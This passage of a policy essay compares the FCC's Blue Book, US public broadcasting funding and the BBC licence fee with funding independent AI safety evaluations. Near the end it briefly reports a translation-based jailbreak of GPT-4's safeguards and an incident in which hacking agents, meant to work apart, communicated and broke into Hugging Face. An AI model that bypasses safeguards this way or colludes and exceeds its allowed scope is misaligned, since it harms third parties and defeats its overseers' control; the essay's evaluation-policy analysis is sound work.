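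Neither case was about a required share of unsponsored time, so the FCC's power to demand one remained untested. Thirteen months after the Blue Book, an educational broadcasters' newsletter, NAEB (1947), complained that the industry had not brought a test case despite having ample time, and said that many station operators privately admitted the charges were valid. The newsletter was not neutral, since educational broadcasters wanted more unsponsored programmes, but an industry sure of winning would have had good reason to sue.

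Critics of the scarcity argument point out that all economic goods are scarce and that the number of channels has grown. Its defenders answer that the government still can't give a licence to everyone who wants one. Whoever is right, a law that made AI developers fund or allow safety evaluations would need another justification, such as the harm their models might do to people who never agreed to the risk.

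### The campaign against the Blue Book

According to Kahn, three people were mainly responsible for the Blue Book: the commissioner Clifford Durr, the staff member Edward Brecher and Charles Siepmann, a consultant and former BBC executive. Broadcasters emphasised such connections when they attacked the report. Riley's interview with the media scholar Victor Pickard, *The FCC, the Public Interest and the Blue Book*, describes their campaign. According to the FCC chairman, the president of the National Association of Broadcasters called the authors "stooges for Communists" and "astigmatic perverts". The trade magazine *Broadcasting* attacked the report in editorials for 15 weeks in a row, accused the FCC of trying to "BBC-ize" American radio, and saw both communism and fascism in its plans. Niles Trammell of NBC, whose words the FCC had used to support sustaining programmes, collected many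 of the editorials in a red-covered booklet that became known as the Red Book.

The FCC had few allies. White described it in 1947 as caught between an uncooperative Congress, courts reluctant to define its powers, and grudging broadcasters, while listeners silently put up with what they got. Charles Denny, who became chairman less than two weeks before the Blue Book came out, vowed not to let anyone "bleach" it, but he left in 1947 to become an executive at NBC. His move can't have encouraged anyone who was waiting for the FCC to act, though it does not prove that he was lenient with the industry.

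### The bid for WBAL

The FCC did choose to make an example of one station, WBAL in Baltimore. The local gas and electric company started the station in 1925 and at first did not plan to run it for profit. WBAL had its own concert orchestra, opera company and string quartet, and a policy of "No Jazz". A holding company owned by the newspaper publisher William Randolph Hearst took over in 1935, when the FCC did not ask buyers for promises about programmes. In one week of April 1944, sustaining programmes made up 12.5 percent of WBAL's time between 8 a.m. and 11 p.m., and from Monday to Friday the station carried none after 2 p.m. It refused 14 of the 19 programmes that NBC had marked as public service that week.

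In February 1946 the FCC ordered a hearing on WBAL's renewal. In September the newspaper columnists Drew Pearson and Robert Allen applied to take over the frequency, arguing from the Blue Book that they would serve Baltimore better. Variety's *FCC Modifies Local Live Rule, Easing Up on Wire News Services* (1946) called their application the biggest bombshell in radio since the Blue Book. It valued the station at $6 million and reported that the FCC had twice postponed the hearing, perhaps in the hope that a rival would come forward. Time's *Radio Hot Seat* remarked that the FCC was now on the hot seat it had prepared for others. The FCC's signals were already mixed, because in the same year it gave Hearst's company a television permit in Baltimore without a hearing (Television Digest and FM Reports, 1946).

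The case lasted until 1951. Broadcasting Telecasting (1951) covered the final arguments. The columnists' lawyer said that if WBAL kept its licence after such an "overabundance of commercial programs", it would be futile for any newcomer to challenge an existing station. WBAL's lawyer replied that the columnists had inadequate finances and that their engineering plans copied WBAL's old filings, including the arithmetic mistakes. The FCC renewed WBAL's licence by four votes to two.

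The FCC renewed WBAL's licence on the principle that a broadcaster's past performance is the best guide to its future. According to the *Briefing Book on Broadcast License Renewal, 1971-1974*, a good record outweighed a challenger's advantages, such as living locally or owning no other media. The FCC had published WBAL's 1944 record as a bad example, but five years of proceedings gave the station time to build a better one. By September 1946, *Variety* had noticed that it was adding sustaining and public-service programmes in an "eleventh-hour effort" to save itself. Baltimore's listeners presumably benefited, but other owners could see that a station had time to improve after the FCC objected.

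No station lost its licence for carrying too few sustaining programmes. In 1970 the FCC was still citing the WBAL case as the leading decision in favour of existing licensees.

### The 1960 statement

The FCC reviewed programming again after scandals over rigged quiz shows and payola, the bribing of stations to play particular records. It heard more than 90 witnesses over 19 days and published a policy statement on 29 July 1960. Most of the statement resembles the Blue Book. Licensees remain responsible for what they broadcast, and the FCC lists 14 elements of good service, including educational programmes, public affairs, local talent and service to minority groups.

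However, the FCC reversed itself on sustaining programmes in a single sentence. It found "no public interest basis for distinguishing between sustaining and commercially sponsored programs" when judging a station's performance. It added that stations must still keep enough flexibility to meet public needs.

The FCC's reasons were practical. It thought sponsorship of public affairs programmes might encourage broadcasters to try harder, and witnesses told it that under modern conditions sponsors made such programmes more available. Advertising executives testified that money for public affairs programmes was going unused. There was also "some convincing evidence" that affiliates were more likely to carry a network's cultural and public affairs programmes if the programmes had a sponsor.

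The last of these reasons is the best, and the Blue Book's clearance figures support it. Affiliates had turned down many unsponsored programmes, and a sponsor's money gave them a reason to accept. But this argument applies only to programmes that a sponsor is willing to buy, and the FCC had wanted sustaining time largely for programmes that sponsors would not buy. Much of the testimony also came from people who sold or bought advertising.

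In place of the sustaining test, the FCC required each applicant to find out the "tastes, needs and desires" of its community, by canvassing listeners and consulting local leaders, and to say how it would meet them. Frank Stanton of CBS, another of the FCC's witnesses for sustaining programmes in 1946, had opposed this idea in January. In testimony reported in Broadcasting Telecasting's *Stanton Hits Program Power* (1960), he warned that reviewing how stations assessed public needs would be "a field day for lawyers". But the industry hardly objected. Kahn attributes this to stations preferring surveys and forms to rules about what they broadcast, and judged the FCC's enforcement as half-hearted as the opposition.

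### The end of the logs

The FCC kept up the formalities for another two decades. In the FCC's *Renewal Standards* (1969), two dissenting commissioners objected that their colleagues had just renewed every licence in three states and the District of Columbia with very little inquiry into the stations' performance. In the 1980s, new commissioners decided that competition would serve the public well enough. They held that the existing duties were too vague to enforce properly and too great a threat to broadcasters' free speech.

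The FCC then removed most of what remained of the 1946 mechanism. According to the Advisory Committee on Public Interest Obligations of Digital Broadcasters, stations no longer had to keep programme logs, limit advertising, survey their communities or broadcast a minimum amount of public affairs programming. Licence renewal became nearly automatic, on a form so short that people called it a postcard. The FCC also abolished most of the fairness doctrine, which had required stations to air conflicting views on public issues.

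### Which explanations hold up

The Blue Book's most obvious flaw was that it set no minimum share of sustaining time. Stations could not tell how much was enough, and the FCC could not easily show that a station had fallen short. A minimum would have made violations easier to prove, but the FCC also had to be willing to punish them. KIEV promised a specific number of hours and missed it by more than 11 hours out of 12, and the FCC still renewed its licence. After 1960 the FCC did adopt minimum amounts of news, public affairs and other non-entertainment programmes, though not of sustaining ones, and these minimums lasted only until the 1980s.

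The sustaining requirement failed in large part because the FCC had few penalties to enforce it. The FCC could put a station on a temporary licence or require a hearing, but beyond that it could only close the station. For an owner like Hearst that meant losing a property worth millions, and in a small town it could leave listeners with no local station. The FCC recognised this gap and in 1960 asked Congress for the power to impose fines and temporary suspensions. Congress authorised fines that September, a few weeks after the FCC had dropped the sustaining test. In Baltimore, though, another applicant was ready to replace Hearst's station, so listeners need not have lost a service, and the FCC still renewed Hearst's licence.

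Threats did have some effect. Besides WBAL's late additions, Pickard told Riley of anecdotal evidence that some stations broadcast more public affairs after 1946, especially documentaries. The broadcasters' association issued a stronger code in 1948. In 1961 a new FCC chairman, Newton Minow, called television a "vast wasteland" and promised to look harder at licence renewals. Networks and stations responded with more public affairs and better children's programmes. Kahn writes that the improvement lasted about as long as Minow's 28 months as chairman.

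*The Battle Over the FCC Blue Book* (Pickard, 2011) concludes that red-baiting defeated the FCC's policy. Red-baiting surely made the policy harder to enforce, but it cannot explain why the FCC was so lenient with KIEV in 1940, or why it routinely renewed licences before 1945, when its chairman partly blamed a staff shortage for the practice. Kahn's explanation fits both periods better. He thinks a real requirement to air balanced and unsponsored programmes threatened commercial radio's profits so seriously that neither the industry nor Congress nor the FCC wanted it enforced.

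Broadcasters' best argument was about free speech. An agency that can refuse to renew a station's licence every three years does not need to ban anything, because a nervous owner will guess what it wants and comply. The FCC came to share some of this worry. In 1960 it quoted Justice William Douglas's warning that it may be a short step from making people hear a cultural programme to making them hear a political one. It also accepted that the First Amendment forbids government interference even when the aim is to help free speech.

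The FCC could calculate the percentages by counting sponsors, without judging what anyone had said on the air, but parts of its plan did require such judgements. To decide whether an affiliate had been right to refuse a network's literary discussion in favour of a local show, the FCC had to compare the two. The lack of a clear standard made this worse because it invited charges of arbitrariness, as Pickard's *America's Battle for Media Democracy* (2014) observes. A fixed minimum would have answered those charges, but critics would then have accused the government of dictating the schedule.

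Broadcasters could also argue that most people were content. Broadcasting (1950) cited a 1946 study, done for the industry, in which three out of five listeners preferred programmes with advertising. That finding is a fair answer to anyone who thought the public hated commercials, but it is weak evidence about the listeners the FCC wanted sustaining time to serve, who were by definition a minority.

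Apart from the FCC's reluctance to enforce it, the sustaining test was flawed because it measured who had paid for a programme, which was only a rough guide to what listeners got. The smallest stations reported the highest share of sustaining time, probably because they had trouble selling it. A station that filled its unsold hours with records would have looked better on the FCC's form than one that found a sponsor for an orchestra. The equivalent mistake for AI would be to count the evaluations a developer had not paid for without asking what they tested.

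The test also did not depend on who controlled a programme's content. The CBS journalist Edward R. Murrow told broadcasters in 1958 that the networks could not afford to pay for everything themselves and that the FCC could not or would not discipline stations. He suggested that each of the 20 or 30 largest sponsors give up one or two of its regular programmes a year. The network would replace them with serious programmes in which the sponsor had no say, and the sponsor would still pay for the time so that affiliates would carry them. Under the 1946 definition, these programmes would have counted as commercial because a sponsor paid for the time.

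## How did unsponsored broadcasting get its own channel and money?

Murrow's scheme would have kept serious programmes on commercial stations, paid for by sponsors. By 1958, however, the United States had already begun to reserve frequencies for stations without advertising, and it later helped fund those stations from taxes. The first federal money for programmes came more than 30 years after the first serious attempt in Congress to secure such frequencies.

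### The promise that won in 1934

In 1934 the Paulist Fathers, a Catholic order in New York, lobbied Congress with educators and parts of the labour movement for a guaranteed share of the airwaves. Their proposal, printed in the broadcasters' association newsletter (NAB, 1934), would have cancelled every broadcasting licence within 90 days and required the new commission to reallocate the frequencies, with a quarter of all facilities going to non-profit groups. These groups could have sold some airtime to support their stations, so opponents could argue that the stations would be effectively commercial. The Senate rejected the proposal by 42 votes to 23.

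According to Broadcasting (1935), Congress inserted a provision for a study after this "prodigious lobbying effort" failed. The provision, section 307(c) of the Communications Act of 1934, required the FCC to consider whether Congress should allocate "fixed percentages" of radio facilities to non-profit programmes or groups.

Commercial broadcasters had a strong incentive to appear generous at the hearings that followed. Merlin Aylesworth of NBC testified that if his network did not serve the public, "the Commission will give the license to others". William Paley of CBS said that the network could keep its side of the bargain only by cooperating with "all public spirited groups". The FCC accepted these assurances and advised Congress against reserving any broadcasting facilities for non-profit groups. It reasoned that these groups would do better on existing stations, which already had expensive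 equipment and an established audience. But it added that the broadcasters would have to cooperate in good faith, under FCC supervision.

This advice was defensible in the middle of the Depression. Most of the stations that colleges and schools had started in the 1920s had already closed, many of them for lack of money, and a quarter of the frequencies would not have covered any station's running costs. The weakness was that the FCC had given up a reservation, which would have needed little policing once it was in place, for a promise that needed constant policing. Its handling of KIEV and WBAL shows how little policing it was willing to do.

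### Channels without money

The FCC did reserve frequencies soon afterwards, but in parts of the spectrum that commercial stations had not yet filled. In 1938 it created a class of "non-commercial educational broadcast" stations. The FCC explained in an early annual report that these stations could send lessons to schools and broadcast education and entertainment to the general public, but could not carry commercial programmes. In 1945, when the FCC moved FM radio to its present band, it reserved 20 of the 100 channels for non-commercial educational stations, though hardly anyone owned a set that could receive them.

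Television followed a similar course. The FCC stopped granting new television licences in 1948 while it worked out a national plan for the channels, and one of its commissioners, Frieda Hennock, campaigned for educators to have a share. On 14 April 1952, the FCC issued an order reserving 242 of about 2,050 local channels for them (reprinted in part in Kahn, 1978, *Documents of American Broadcasting*). About two-thirds of the reserved channels were in the ultra-high-frequency band, which most television sets of the time could not pick up, and manufacturers did not have to build sets that could until 1964.

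A reservation protected educators from being outbid and gave them time, because a channel could stay empty for years while a university or a city raised the money to use it. But educators still had to find money for studios, transmitters and programmes. The Ford Foundation, a private charity, met much of the cost in the 1950s. Congress first contributed in 1962, when it authorised $32 million over five years, for equipment only.

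The educational stations therefore had the opposite problem from the networks of 1946, which could afford good unsponsored programmes but often failed to get them on the air. An AI evaluator with full access to a model but no budget would be in much the same position as a school board that had a channel but could not afford to make programmes for it.

### The Carnegie Commission's tax on television sets

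In January 1967 a private group, the Carnegie Commission on Educational Television, published a plan to give these stations a steady income. James Killian, a former president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led the commission, and the Carnegie Corporation, a foundation, paid for it. The commission proposed that manufacturers pay a tax on each television set they sold, starting at 2 percent of the factory price and rising to 5 percent. It expected the tax to raise about $40 million a year at the lower rate and $100 million at the higher one.

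The money would have gone into a trust fund for a new Corporation for Public Television, which could draw on it without asking Congress for a budget every year. To limit the president's influence over the corporation's board, the commission proposed that the president appoint six of its 12 members, with the Senate's consent, and that those six choose the rest.

The tax was roughly fair, since anyone who bought a set could watch the programmes. It was also familiar, because Congress had abolished a 10 percent tax on sets only two years earlier. But it would have charged people who never watched educational television, and its income would have risen and fallen with set sales.

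Congress adopted neither the tax nor the method of choosing the board. Set manufacturers opposed the tax. Treasury officials and Wilbur Mills, who chaired the House committee that wrote tax law, disliked taxes reserved for a single purpose. They argued, reasonably, that money in a trust fund is not weighed against other needs, so it can keep being spent after the need for it has passed. The Carnegie Commission did not want politicians to weigh the fund against other needs, because the programmes might criticise them.

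In a message to Congress on 28 February 1967, President Lyndon Johnson avoided the dispute by asking for $9 million for the first year and postponing the question of long-term finance. He signed the Public Broadcasting Act on 7 November. Congress had expanded the corporation's work to include radio, renamed it the Corporation for Public Broadcasting (CPB), and let the president appoint all 15 directors, with the Senate's consent and no more than eight from one party. The first appropriation was $5 million. Congress never replaced this temporary arrangement with a dedicated tax, and CPB depended on appropriations until it lost them in 2025.

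### A corporation in between

The Corporation for Public Broadcasting (CPB) was meant to protect programmes from political control. It was a private non-profit body that distributed money from Congress, mainly to local stations. Congress barred it from running stations and barred federal officials from directing it or the broadcasters it supported.

The arrangement failed its first serious test within five years. In 1972 Congress approved a bill authorising $155 million for CPB over two years. President Richard Nixon vetoed it on 30 June, saying that power had moved from local stations to the centre. Public broadcasters did disagree among themselves about this, but White House papers released in 1979 show that Nixon and his aides also disliked the politics of public broadcasting's news programmes and had discussed cutting off its money. CPB's president and chairman left soon after the veto.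 By early 1973 Nixon's appointees held a majority on the board, which declined to pay for most of the public affairs series then on the air.

Nixon could get this result without breaking the rule against federal control, because he could veto the budget and choose the directors. Together, these powers gave him most of the control the rule was meant to prevent. The Carnegie Commission's plan would have weakened both powers.

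Under a 1975 law, Congress began voting money for the Corporation for Public Broadcasting two years ahead, so that a politician angry about a programme could threaten only a distant budget. It also tied the federal contribution to how much stations raised from other sources. But Congress could still take the money back before it was spent, and in 1981 it withdrew $35 million of the $172 million it had already voted for 1983.

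A bill before the House Subcommittee on Communications would have let a private endowment control programme money while a federal agency made grants for stations' running costs, on the assumption that only the programme money needed protection. Henry Geller, who ran the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, argued in testimony printed in the subcommittee's *The Communications Act of 1978* (1979) that the operating grants needed protection too, because an agency that disliked a station's programmes could cut its grant and say that it was reducing administrative waste. He also objected that the president would choose the endowment's board in the same way as CPB's. He had no better method to offer, but said he hoped that a second Carnegie Commission, then at work, would find one.

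### The end of federal money

President Donald Trump ordered an end to federal funding of National Public Radio (NPR) and the television network PBS in May 2025. Michigan Public's *Corporation for Public Broadcasting says it's shutting down* (2025) reports that in July Congress took back $1.1 billion, all of CPB's money through the 2027 fiscal year, in a largely party-line vote on a $9 billion package of cuts that the White House had requested. The Senate could pass the package by a simple majority, whereas an ordinary spending bill usually needs 60 of its 100 votes to get past a filibuster. Advance funding was meant to give CPB two years' warning of a cut, but Congress cancelled both years at once.

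Poynter's *Corporation for Public Broadcasting to close after Congress pulls funding* notes that CPB was legally independent but that the federal government paid for all of it. Its money ran out on 30 September 2025. On 5 January 2026 CPB announced that its board had voted to dissolve it, according to TheWrap's *Corporation for Public Broadcasting Votes to Dissolve After Trump Administration Defunding*. The directors could have kept CPB open without funding in case the money returned, but a president could still have filled its board. MPR News' *Corporation for Public Broadcasting votes itself out of existence* (2026) reports that they presented closure as a way to protect the integrity of public media.

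In March 2026 a federal judge blocked the president's order against public broadcasters as a violation of the First Amendment. Oregon's public broadcaster, OPB (2026), welcomed the ruling but told its members that it did not restore the money Congress had withdrawn.

Congress has since restored a little funding through Bureau of Indian Affairs grants, which are available to stations that serve Native American tribes. But in June 2026 a House subcommittee again left public broadcasting out of its spending bill, this time for the 2027 fiscal year (Jacobson, 2026, *House Appropriations Committee Shuns Public Broadcasting Again*). The public television stations' association has asked Congress for a new fund to support local stations (Winslow, 2026, *APTS Urges Congress to Create a New Fund for Local Public Stations*).

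The stations themselves have done better than many people feared. Folkenflik (2026) surveyed them a year after the vote in *Rage-giving, innovation and cuts*, a report for NPR that the network's executives did not review. More than 500 people had lost their jobs, but NPR still had 242 member stations, two fewer than before. Federal money had made up 8 to 10 percent of the average public radio station's budget and a larger share in television, so most stations had other income. Many also received donations from listeners who were angry about the cuts.

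WNIN in Evansville, Indiana, lost about $1.5 million in state and federal money, roughly half its budget, and laid off a fifth of its staff. Its members then gave a little over $1 million, about 40 percent more than usual, and a temporary fund set up by charities also helped. The station expected to end the year with a surplus. South Dakota Public Broadcasting raised a record $8 million from donors, who had begun to give more even before Congress passed the bill, but it still dismissed seven of its 11 journalists and later rehired one. To keep its state grant, it had promised the state government full coverage of the legislature and high-school sports, so when it lost federal money, the newsroom was the main thing left to cut.

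Some conservative critics had always argued that people who value public media could pay for it themselves. The first year after defunding gives them some support, but it is too early to conclude much. The president of KCRW in Los Angeles told Folkenflik that donations were already returning to their old level. Rural stations had relied most on federal money and have the fewest donors. Protect My Public Media's *A Year After Defunding* (2026) reports that stations are putting off repairs and that the loss of funds helped to end over-the-air service in at least one rural region. The group is a campaign organisation with an interest in bad news, but a good year of donations can also hide damage such as delayed maintenance.

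CPB closed while most of the stations it supported survived, mainly because the stations had more funders. This is only partly encouraging for an AI evaluator. Listeners gave because they used the service every day and knew what they would lose, but an organisation that tests how useful models are to weapon-makers has no such audience.

### What the BBC licence fee has bought

Britain uses a licence fee instead. Any household that watches live television on any channel, or uses the BBC's streaming service, must buy a licence, which cost £174.50 from April 2025. Most of the proceeds go to the BBC, which received about £3.8 billion from the fee in 2024–25. That is about £55 per person in the country, compared with about $1.60 per American from CPB's last appropriations. In its first years the BBC also received a royalty on every radio set sold, similar to what the Carnegie Commission later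 proposed.

Because of the fee, the BBC does not need advertisers on its British services or a yearly vote on its budget. But ministers still set the amount by regulation, usually under a settlement that lasts several years. The government also renews the BBC's royal charter about once a decade, and the method of funding can change at each renewal. The present charter expires at the end of 2027.

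These settlements have often gone badly for the BBC. In October 2010, after a few days of talks, ministers froze the fee at £145.50 for six years and made the BBC pay for its World Service, which the Foreign Office had funded until then. In 2015 they made it pay for free licences for people over 75, a welfare benefit that earlier governments had funded from general taxes. The BBC later restricted the free licences to pensioners on low incomes. In 2022 ministers froze the fee again, at £159, and said it would rise with inflation from April 2024. They then used a lower measure of inflation than the BBC had expected, so the fee rose to £169.50 instead of about £173.

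A multi-year settlement is thus easier to change than it looks. Still, none of these decisions was nearly as severe as what happened to CPB. A government that wanted to abolish the licence fee mid-charter would have to find another way to pay for services that most of the country uses, and millions of voters would notice within a day.

The BBC's record under political pressure is mixed. During the Suez crisis of 1956, it broadcast the opposition leader's attack on the war over the objections of the prime minister, Anthony Eden. Eden's government threatened to cut the budget of the overseas service, which depended on a direct grant. It could not so easily put the same pressure on the domestic service, which had carried the speech and was funded by the licence fee. In 1985, the BBC's governors withdrew a documentary about Northern Ireland after the home secretary asked them to. Journalists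 went on strike, and the BBC showed the film a few months later with small changes. The licence fee did not protect the BBC in that case because the government appointed the governors, a weakness CPB also had in 1973.

People also object to the fee itself. A poor household pays as much as a rich one, and people who watch only other channels must still pay. Failure to pay is a criminal offence. Some of the BBC's security comes from this unpopular compulsion, so a government can't get the same security without it.

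### A fee in place of a duty

American reformers also proposed releasing commercial stations from their public-service duties and charging them for it. The 1978 bill that Geller criticised, which did not pass, included a version of this. Congress would have given the new programme endowment up to $200 million a year through 1983, and after that licence fees would have funded it. The fees were also meant to cover the regulator's costs and loans for rural telecommunications and minority owners, so public broadcasting would have had to compete for the money. Kahn put spending on broadcast advertising at about $10 billion a year at the time, so $200 million was about 2 percent of it.

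Geller's name later became attached to the proposal, but in 1978 he opposed a central part of it. He told the House Subcommittee on Communications that any such fees should go to the general treasury, including those that radio stations might pay "in lieu of their present public trustee obligations". Congress could then decide separately how much public broadcasting should get. The Treasury had earlier objected to the Carnegie tax on the same grounds. By the 1990s Geller had changed his mind and wanted the fees to support public broadcasting, because he thought decades of trying to enforce the public trustee obligations had failed.

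The idea came up again when commercial television stations received free extra channels for digital broadcasting. President Bill Clinton appointed the Advisory Committee on Public Interest Obligations of Digital Broadcasters, known as the Gore Commission after the vice president, to consider what the stations owed the public in return. Its members, who included broadcasters and their critics, discussed the fee under the name "pay or play". Their December 1998 report treated it as an option worth exploring, but Congress did not act on it.

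The strongest argument for a fee is that it is easier to enforce. An official can check whether a station has paid 2 percent of its revenue without listening to any programmes or making the judgements about content that left the Blue Book open to free-speech objections. A fee also sends the money to people who want to make the programmes. A station that carries a literary discussion only because it must has an incentive to make it cheaply and broadcast it at dawn.

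Opponents can reply that the programmes would lose their listeners. The FCC had advised against reserved frequencies in 1935 partly because commercial stations already had the audience, and in the Blue Book it argued that serious programmes gained from sharing a station with popular ones. Later figures partly support this. According to Kahn, public television had about a quarter of the country's television stations in 1978 but averaged 1 percent of the audience. A fee might have paid for better programmes and drawn more viewers, but people who never turned to the public channel would have come across fewer serious programmes than before.

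Setting a fee would also have been hard. By 1998 the duties cost stations little. The Advisory Committee on Public Interest Obligations of Digital Broadcasters notes that in 1996 Congress had lengthened television licences from five years to eight and made it harder for a rival to challenge an existing station. Owners would not willingly have paid much to escape duties they could meet for almost nothing. A fee large enough to matter would therefore have had to be compulsory, and broadcasters would have fought it as a tax.

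The most serious objection is that once Congress has traded the duty for a fee, a later Congress can lower the fee, spend it on something else, or cut its other support for public broadcasting by the same amount. The stations are unlikely to volunteer to take the duty back. This worry was reasonable in 1998, and the events of 2025 have made it much stronger. A levy on AI developers would carry the same risk, and even a developer that had paid in full would still decide who could examine its models.

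## Which safety evaluations will developers not pay for?

Developers already pay for a lot of testing. If evaluation has a gap like the one the FCC saw in radio, it must be in the kinds of tests that developers have little reason to fund.

### What developers buy

Developers can recover the cost of some tests. A developer that learns its model writes insecure code can fix the fault and sell a better product. A bank that wants to use the model to answer customers may ask for evidence that the model will not reveal other people's accounts, and the bank's insurer may want the same evidence before covering the model's mistakes.

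Developers also test models to meet rules of their own. METR's *Updates*, the news page of a non-profit evaluator, names eight companies that had published safety policies by February 2025, including Amazon, Google DeepMind and Meta. These policies typically set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and commit the developer to extra precautions once a model crosses one. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that, based on its own tests and experts' assessments, it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in a forthcoming model, Astra. Developers therefore sometimes pay for tests that produce unfavourable findings about products they are about to release.

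The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes three main purposes for which the Forum's members bring in outsiders. The first is confirmation, in which outsiders check the developer's own work. They may rerun tests, usually those with surprising results or results close to a threshold. The Forum says that reruns often expose errors in the original testing, or show that a small change in the wording of a question changes the result. Outsiders may also ask whether a test measures the right thing, since a quiz on pathogens might measure knowledge of general microbiology instead of the ability to make a weapon. The second purpose is robustness, in which outsiders test the developer's safety claims by methods of their own choosing, or attack the model's safeguards as a criminal might. The third is supplementation, in which outsiders provide expertise or staff that the developer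 lacks.

All three benefit the developer more than anyone else. Confirmation makes its safety claims more believable, robustness testing finds holes before an attacker does, and supplementation saves it from hiring. The Frontier Model Forum lists recommendations that can inform the developer's decisions as one mark of a good assessment, and it excludes checks on regulatory compliance from its account.

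The developer also decides when to involve outsiders and how much. The Forum suggests that targeted confirmation may be enough for a model far from a danger threshold, while a model near one might also benefit from robustness testing. But developers judge that distance mostly from their own tests. If those tests miss a capability, the developer will see no need for the independent methods that might have found it.

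### A shared test and an unwelcome test

A test can go unbought for two quite different reasons, which a little arithmetic makes clear. Suppose that five developers could all use a new test method. It would cost 30 to develop, in any unit of money, and would be worth 10 to each of them. No developer will pay 30 for something worth 10, but together they would get 50 worth of benefit for 30. What each one gains depends on how many share the bill:

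| Developers paying | Each payer's share | Each payer's net gain | Net gain of a developer that stays out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 4 | – |
| 4 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 15 | −5 | 10 |
| 1 | 30 | −20 | 10 |

Every developer would like the others to pay while it uses the method for free. Economists call something like this a public good. People benefit whether or not they paid, so buyers acting alone provide too little of it. The five can still solve the problem by themselves if each promises to pay on the condition that the other four do. A developer that stays out then gets nothing instead of 10, so paying 6 becomes the better choice.

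There is probably some safety evaluation work that developers will not pay for. The Frontier Model Forum says that there are no technical standards for evaluating dangerous capabilities, which makes it hard to compare different assessors' results. A common standard would help every developer a little, but none has much reason to pay for it alone. The Forum's existence shows that developers can cooperate on such things, though perhaps slowly.

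Now suppose that an evaluation also costs 30 but is likely to embarrass the five developers it examines. Each expects to lose 5 through lost sales or a delayed release, while the public gains 100 from knowing the results. If the developers split the bill equally, each pays 6 and loses another 5, leaving it 11 worse off. No other split gives any of them a reason to pay. The evaluation is still well worth doing, because subtracting its cost and the developers' total losses of 25 from the public's gain leaves 45.

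Money alone would solve only the problem of the shared method. If a charity or a government paid the whole 30, the method would get made and the developers would be grateful. But the unwelcome evaluation would still leave each developer 5 worse off, so each would still prefer to keep the evaluators out.

The example is too simple. A developer does not know the result in advance, and a loss of 5 might be a one-in-ten chance of losing 50. The developer may well want to find out privately, so that it can repair the model before anyone notices a problem. It would then pay for the test, but the public would not see the result.

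The five companies also differ. One that expects to look safer than its rivals might gain from a public comparison and give evaluators access. Its rivals would then look as if they had something to hide. They might lose more than 5 as a result, which might persuade them to give access too. This only works if customers or governments notice which companies refused and care about it.

Finally, the 100 is much harder to measure than the 30. People who want a particular evaluation can always claim that the public would gain a lot from it.

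Radio had little that resembled the unwelcome test, because most sponsors were merely indifferent to the programmes they left out.

### The five jobs of sustaining time, applied to evaluation

The FCC wanted sustaining programmes to balance the schedule, cover subjects unsuited to sponsorship, serve minority tastes, give time to non-profit groups and allow experiment. Each of these purposes may have a counterpart in AI, though some match only loosely.

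Balance would mean testing for risks that developers neglect. OpenAI's announcement about Astra mentioned biological, chemical and cyber capabilities and AI self-improvement, all of which could contribute to a catastrophe. More gradual harms, such as people coming to depend on a chatbot for every decision, are harder to fit into a policy built on thresholds. A developer may still test for these harms separately, so their absence from its policy is weak evidence that it neglects them.

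Safety testing also differs from radio scheduling in two ways. A station that aired a soap opera at 2 p.m. could air nothing else then, whereas a developer can add one test without dropping another, at least until it runs short of staff or time. But a New York listener who disliked one station could turn to another, while someone whose bank uses a poorly tested model isn't protected by a rival model's thorough testing.

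The match is closer for programmes that the FCC thought nobody should sponsor. The objection to sponsorship in radio was mostly about taste, while in AI it is that people have no reason to believe the sponsor. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, point out that developers have a conflict of interest when they judge their own models. Outside evaluators that need repeat business from developers have one too. Thurnherr and colleagues want public bodies to do more of the work where neither group can be relied on to put prevention first. They cite research showing that public bodies were more involved in auditing other industries when the risks were high and the information sensitive, but warn that too much public involvement can make a system inefficient.

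This problem of belief affects only reassuring claims. When OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, people had good reason to believe it, because the admission might hurt the company. A developer's statement that its model is safe is much less credible, and agreement from an evaluator it has paid adds only limited credibility. Because believable reassurance is very useful to developers but hard to buy, they have a reason to give access to evaluators they do not pay.

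Programmes for minority tastes correspond to tests for harms to small groups and to speakers of less-used languages. A test in Kiswahili takes about as much work to prepare as one in Spanish, or more if experts are scarce, but it protects far fewer paying customers. The stations in Steiner's model served small audiences last for much the same reason. In the 2025 joint testing exercise, Kenya's public institute translated and annotated the Kiswahili material.

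Developers have one selfish reason to test in small languages. In 2023 researchers at Brown University got past the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-4 by translating harmful requests into languages such as Zulu. Anyone with translation software could have done the same, so the weakness put everyone at risk. But this motive applies only to misuse. A developer could fix that weakness and still have a model that gives Zulu speakers worse medical advice than English speakers. The argument here is based more on costs and incentives than on a count of what developers test, and a count might show that the larger companies do better than the argument predicts.

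The fourth job of sustaining programmes was to give non-profit groups a place to speak. Regulators, courts and the public mostly want answers, often to questions that a developer has no need to ask. A regulator may want to compare five companies' models on the same test, and a court may want to know whether a company could have foreseen a particular harm. Evaluators already do some of this work. METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony on AI incidents in September 2026.

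The comparison is weak because governments and courts have powers that a church or a trade union did not have in 1946. A legislature can fund tests, and a court can order a company to hand over documents, so governments and courts are partly at fault if they lack the evaluations they need.

Experiment is needed because, as Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Developers report results on tests of good behaviour, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra, who took part in one of METR's investigations, thinks plans for outsiders to "verify" and "audit" safety are premature given the state of the science.

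Developers may be more willing to pay to improve the science of evaluation. They have the models, the computers and many of the researchers, and they do a lot of experimental work themselves, as CBS did with the "Columbia Workshop". Thurnherr and colleagues think that private firms are often better suited to this work than government agencies, which tend to be cautious with taxpayers' money. But a developer has little reason to fund a method that would show its existing tests to be worthless.

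### OpenAI and the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents, models that act on their own over many steps, on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately, but some found a way to communicate and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

On 28 July METR published a proposal for how outside researchers could investigate such incidents. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that METR wanted investigators to examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. METR accepted that this could take weeks or months and that a narrower investigation could establish basic facts sooner. The next day METR and OpenAI agreed on a narrower investigation. Given how quickly they agreed, they were probably already talking when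 METR published its proposal, and it is not clear who approached whom.

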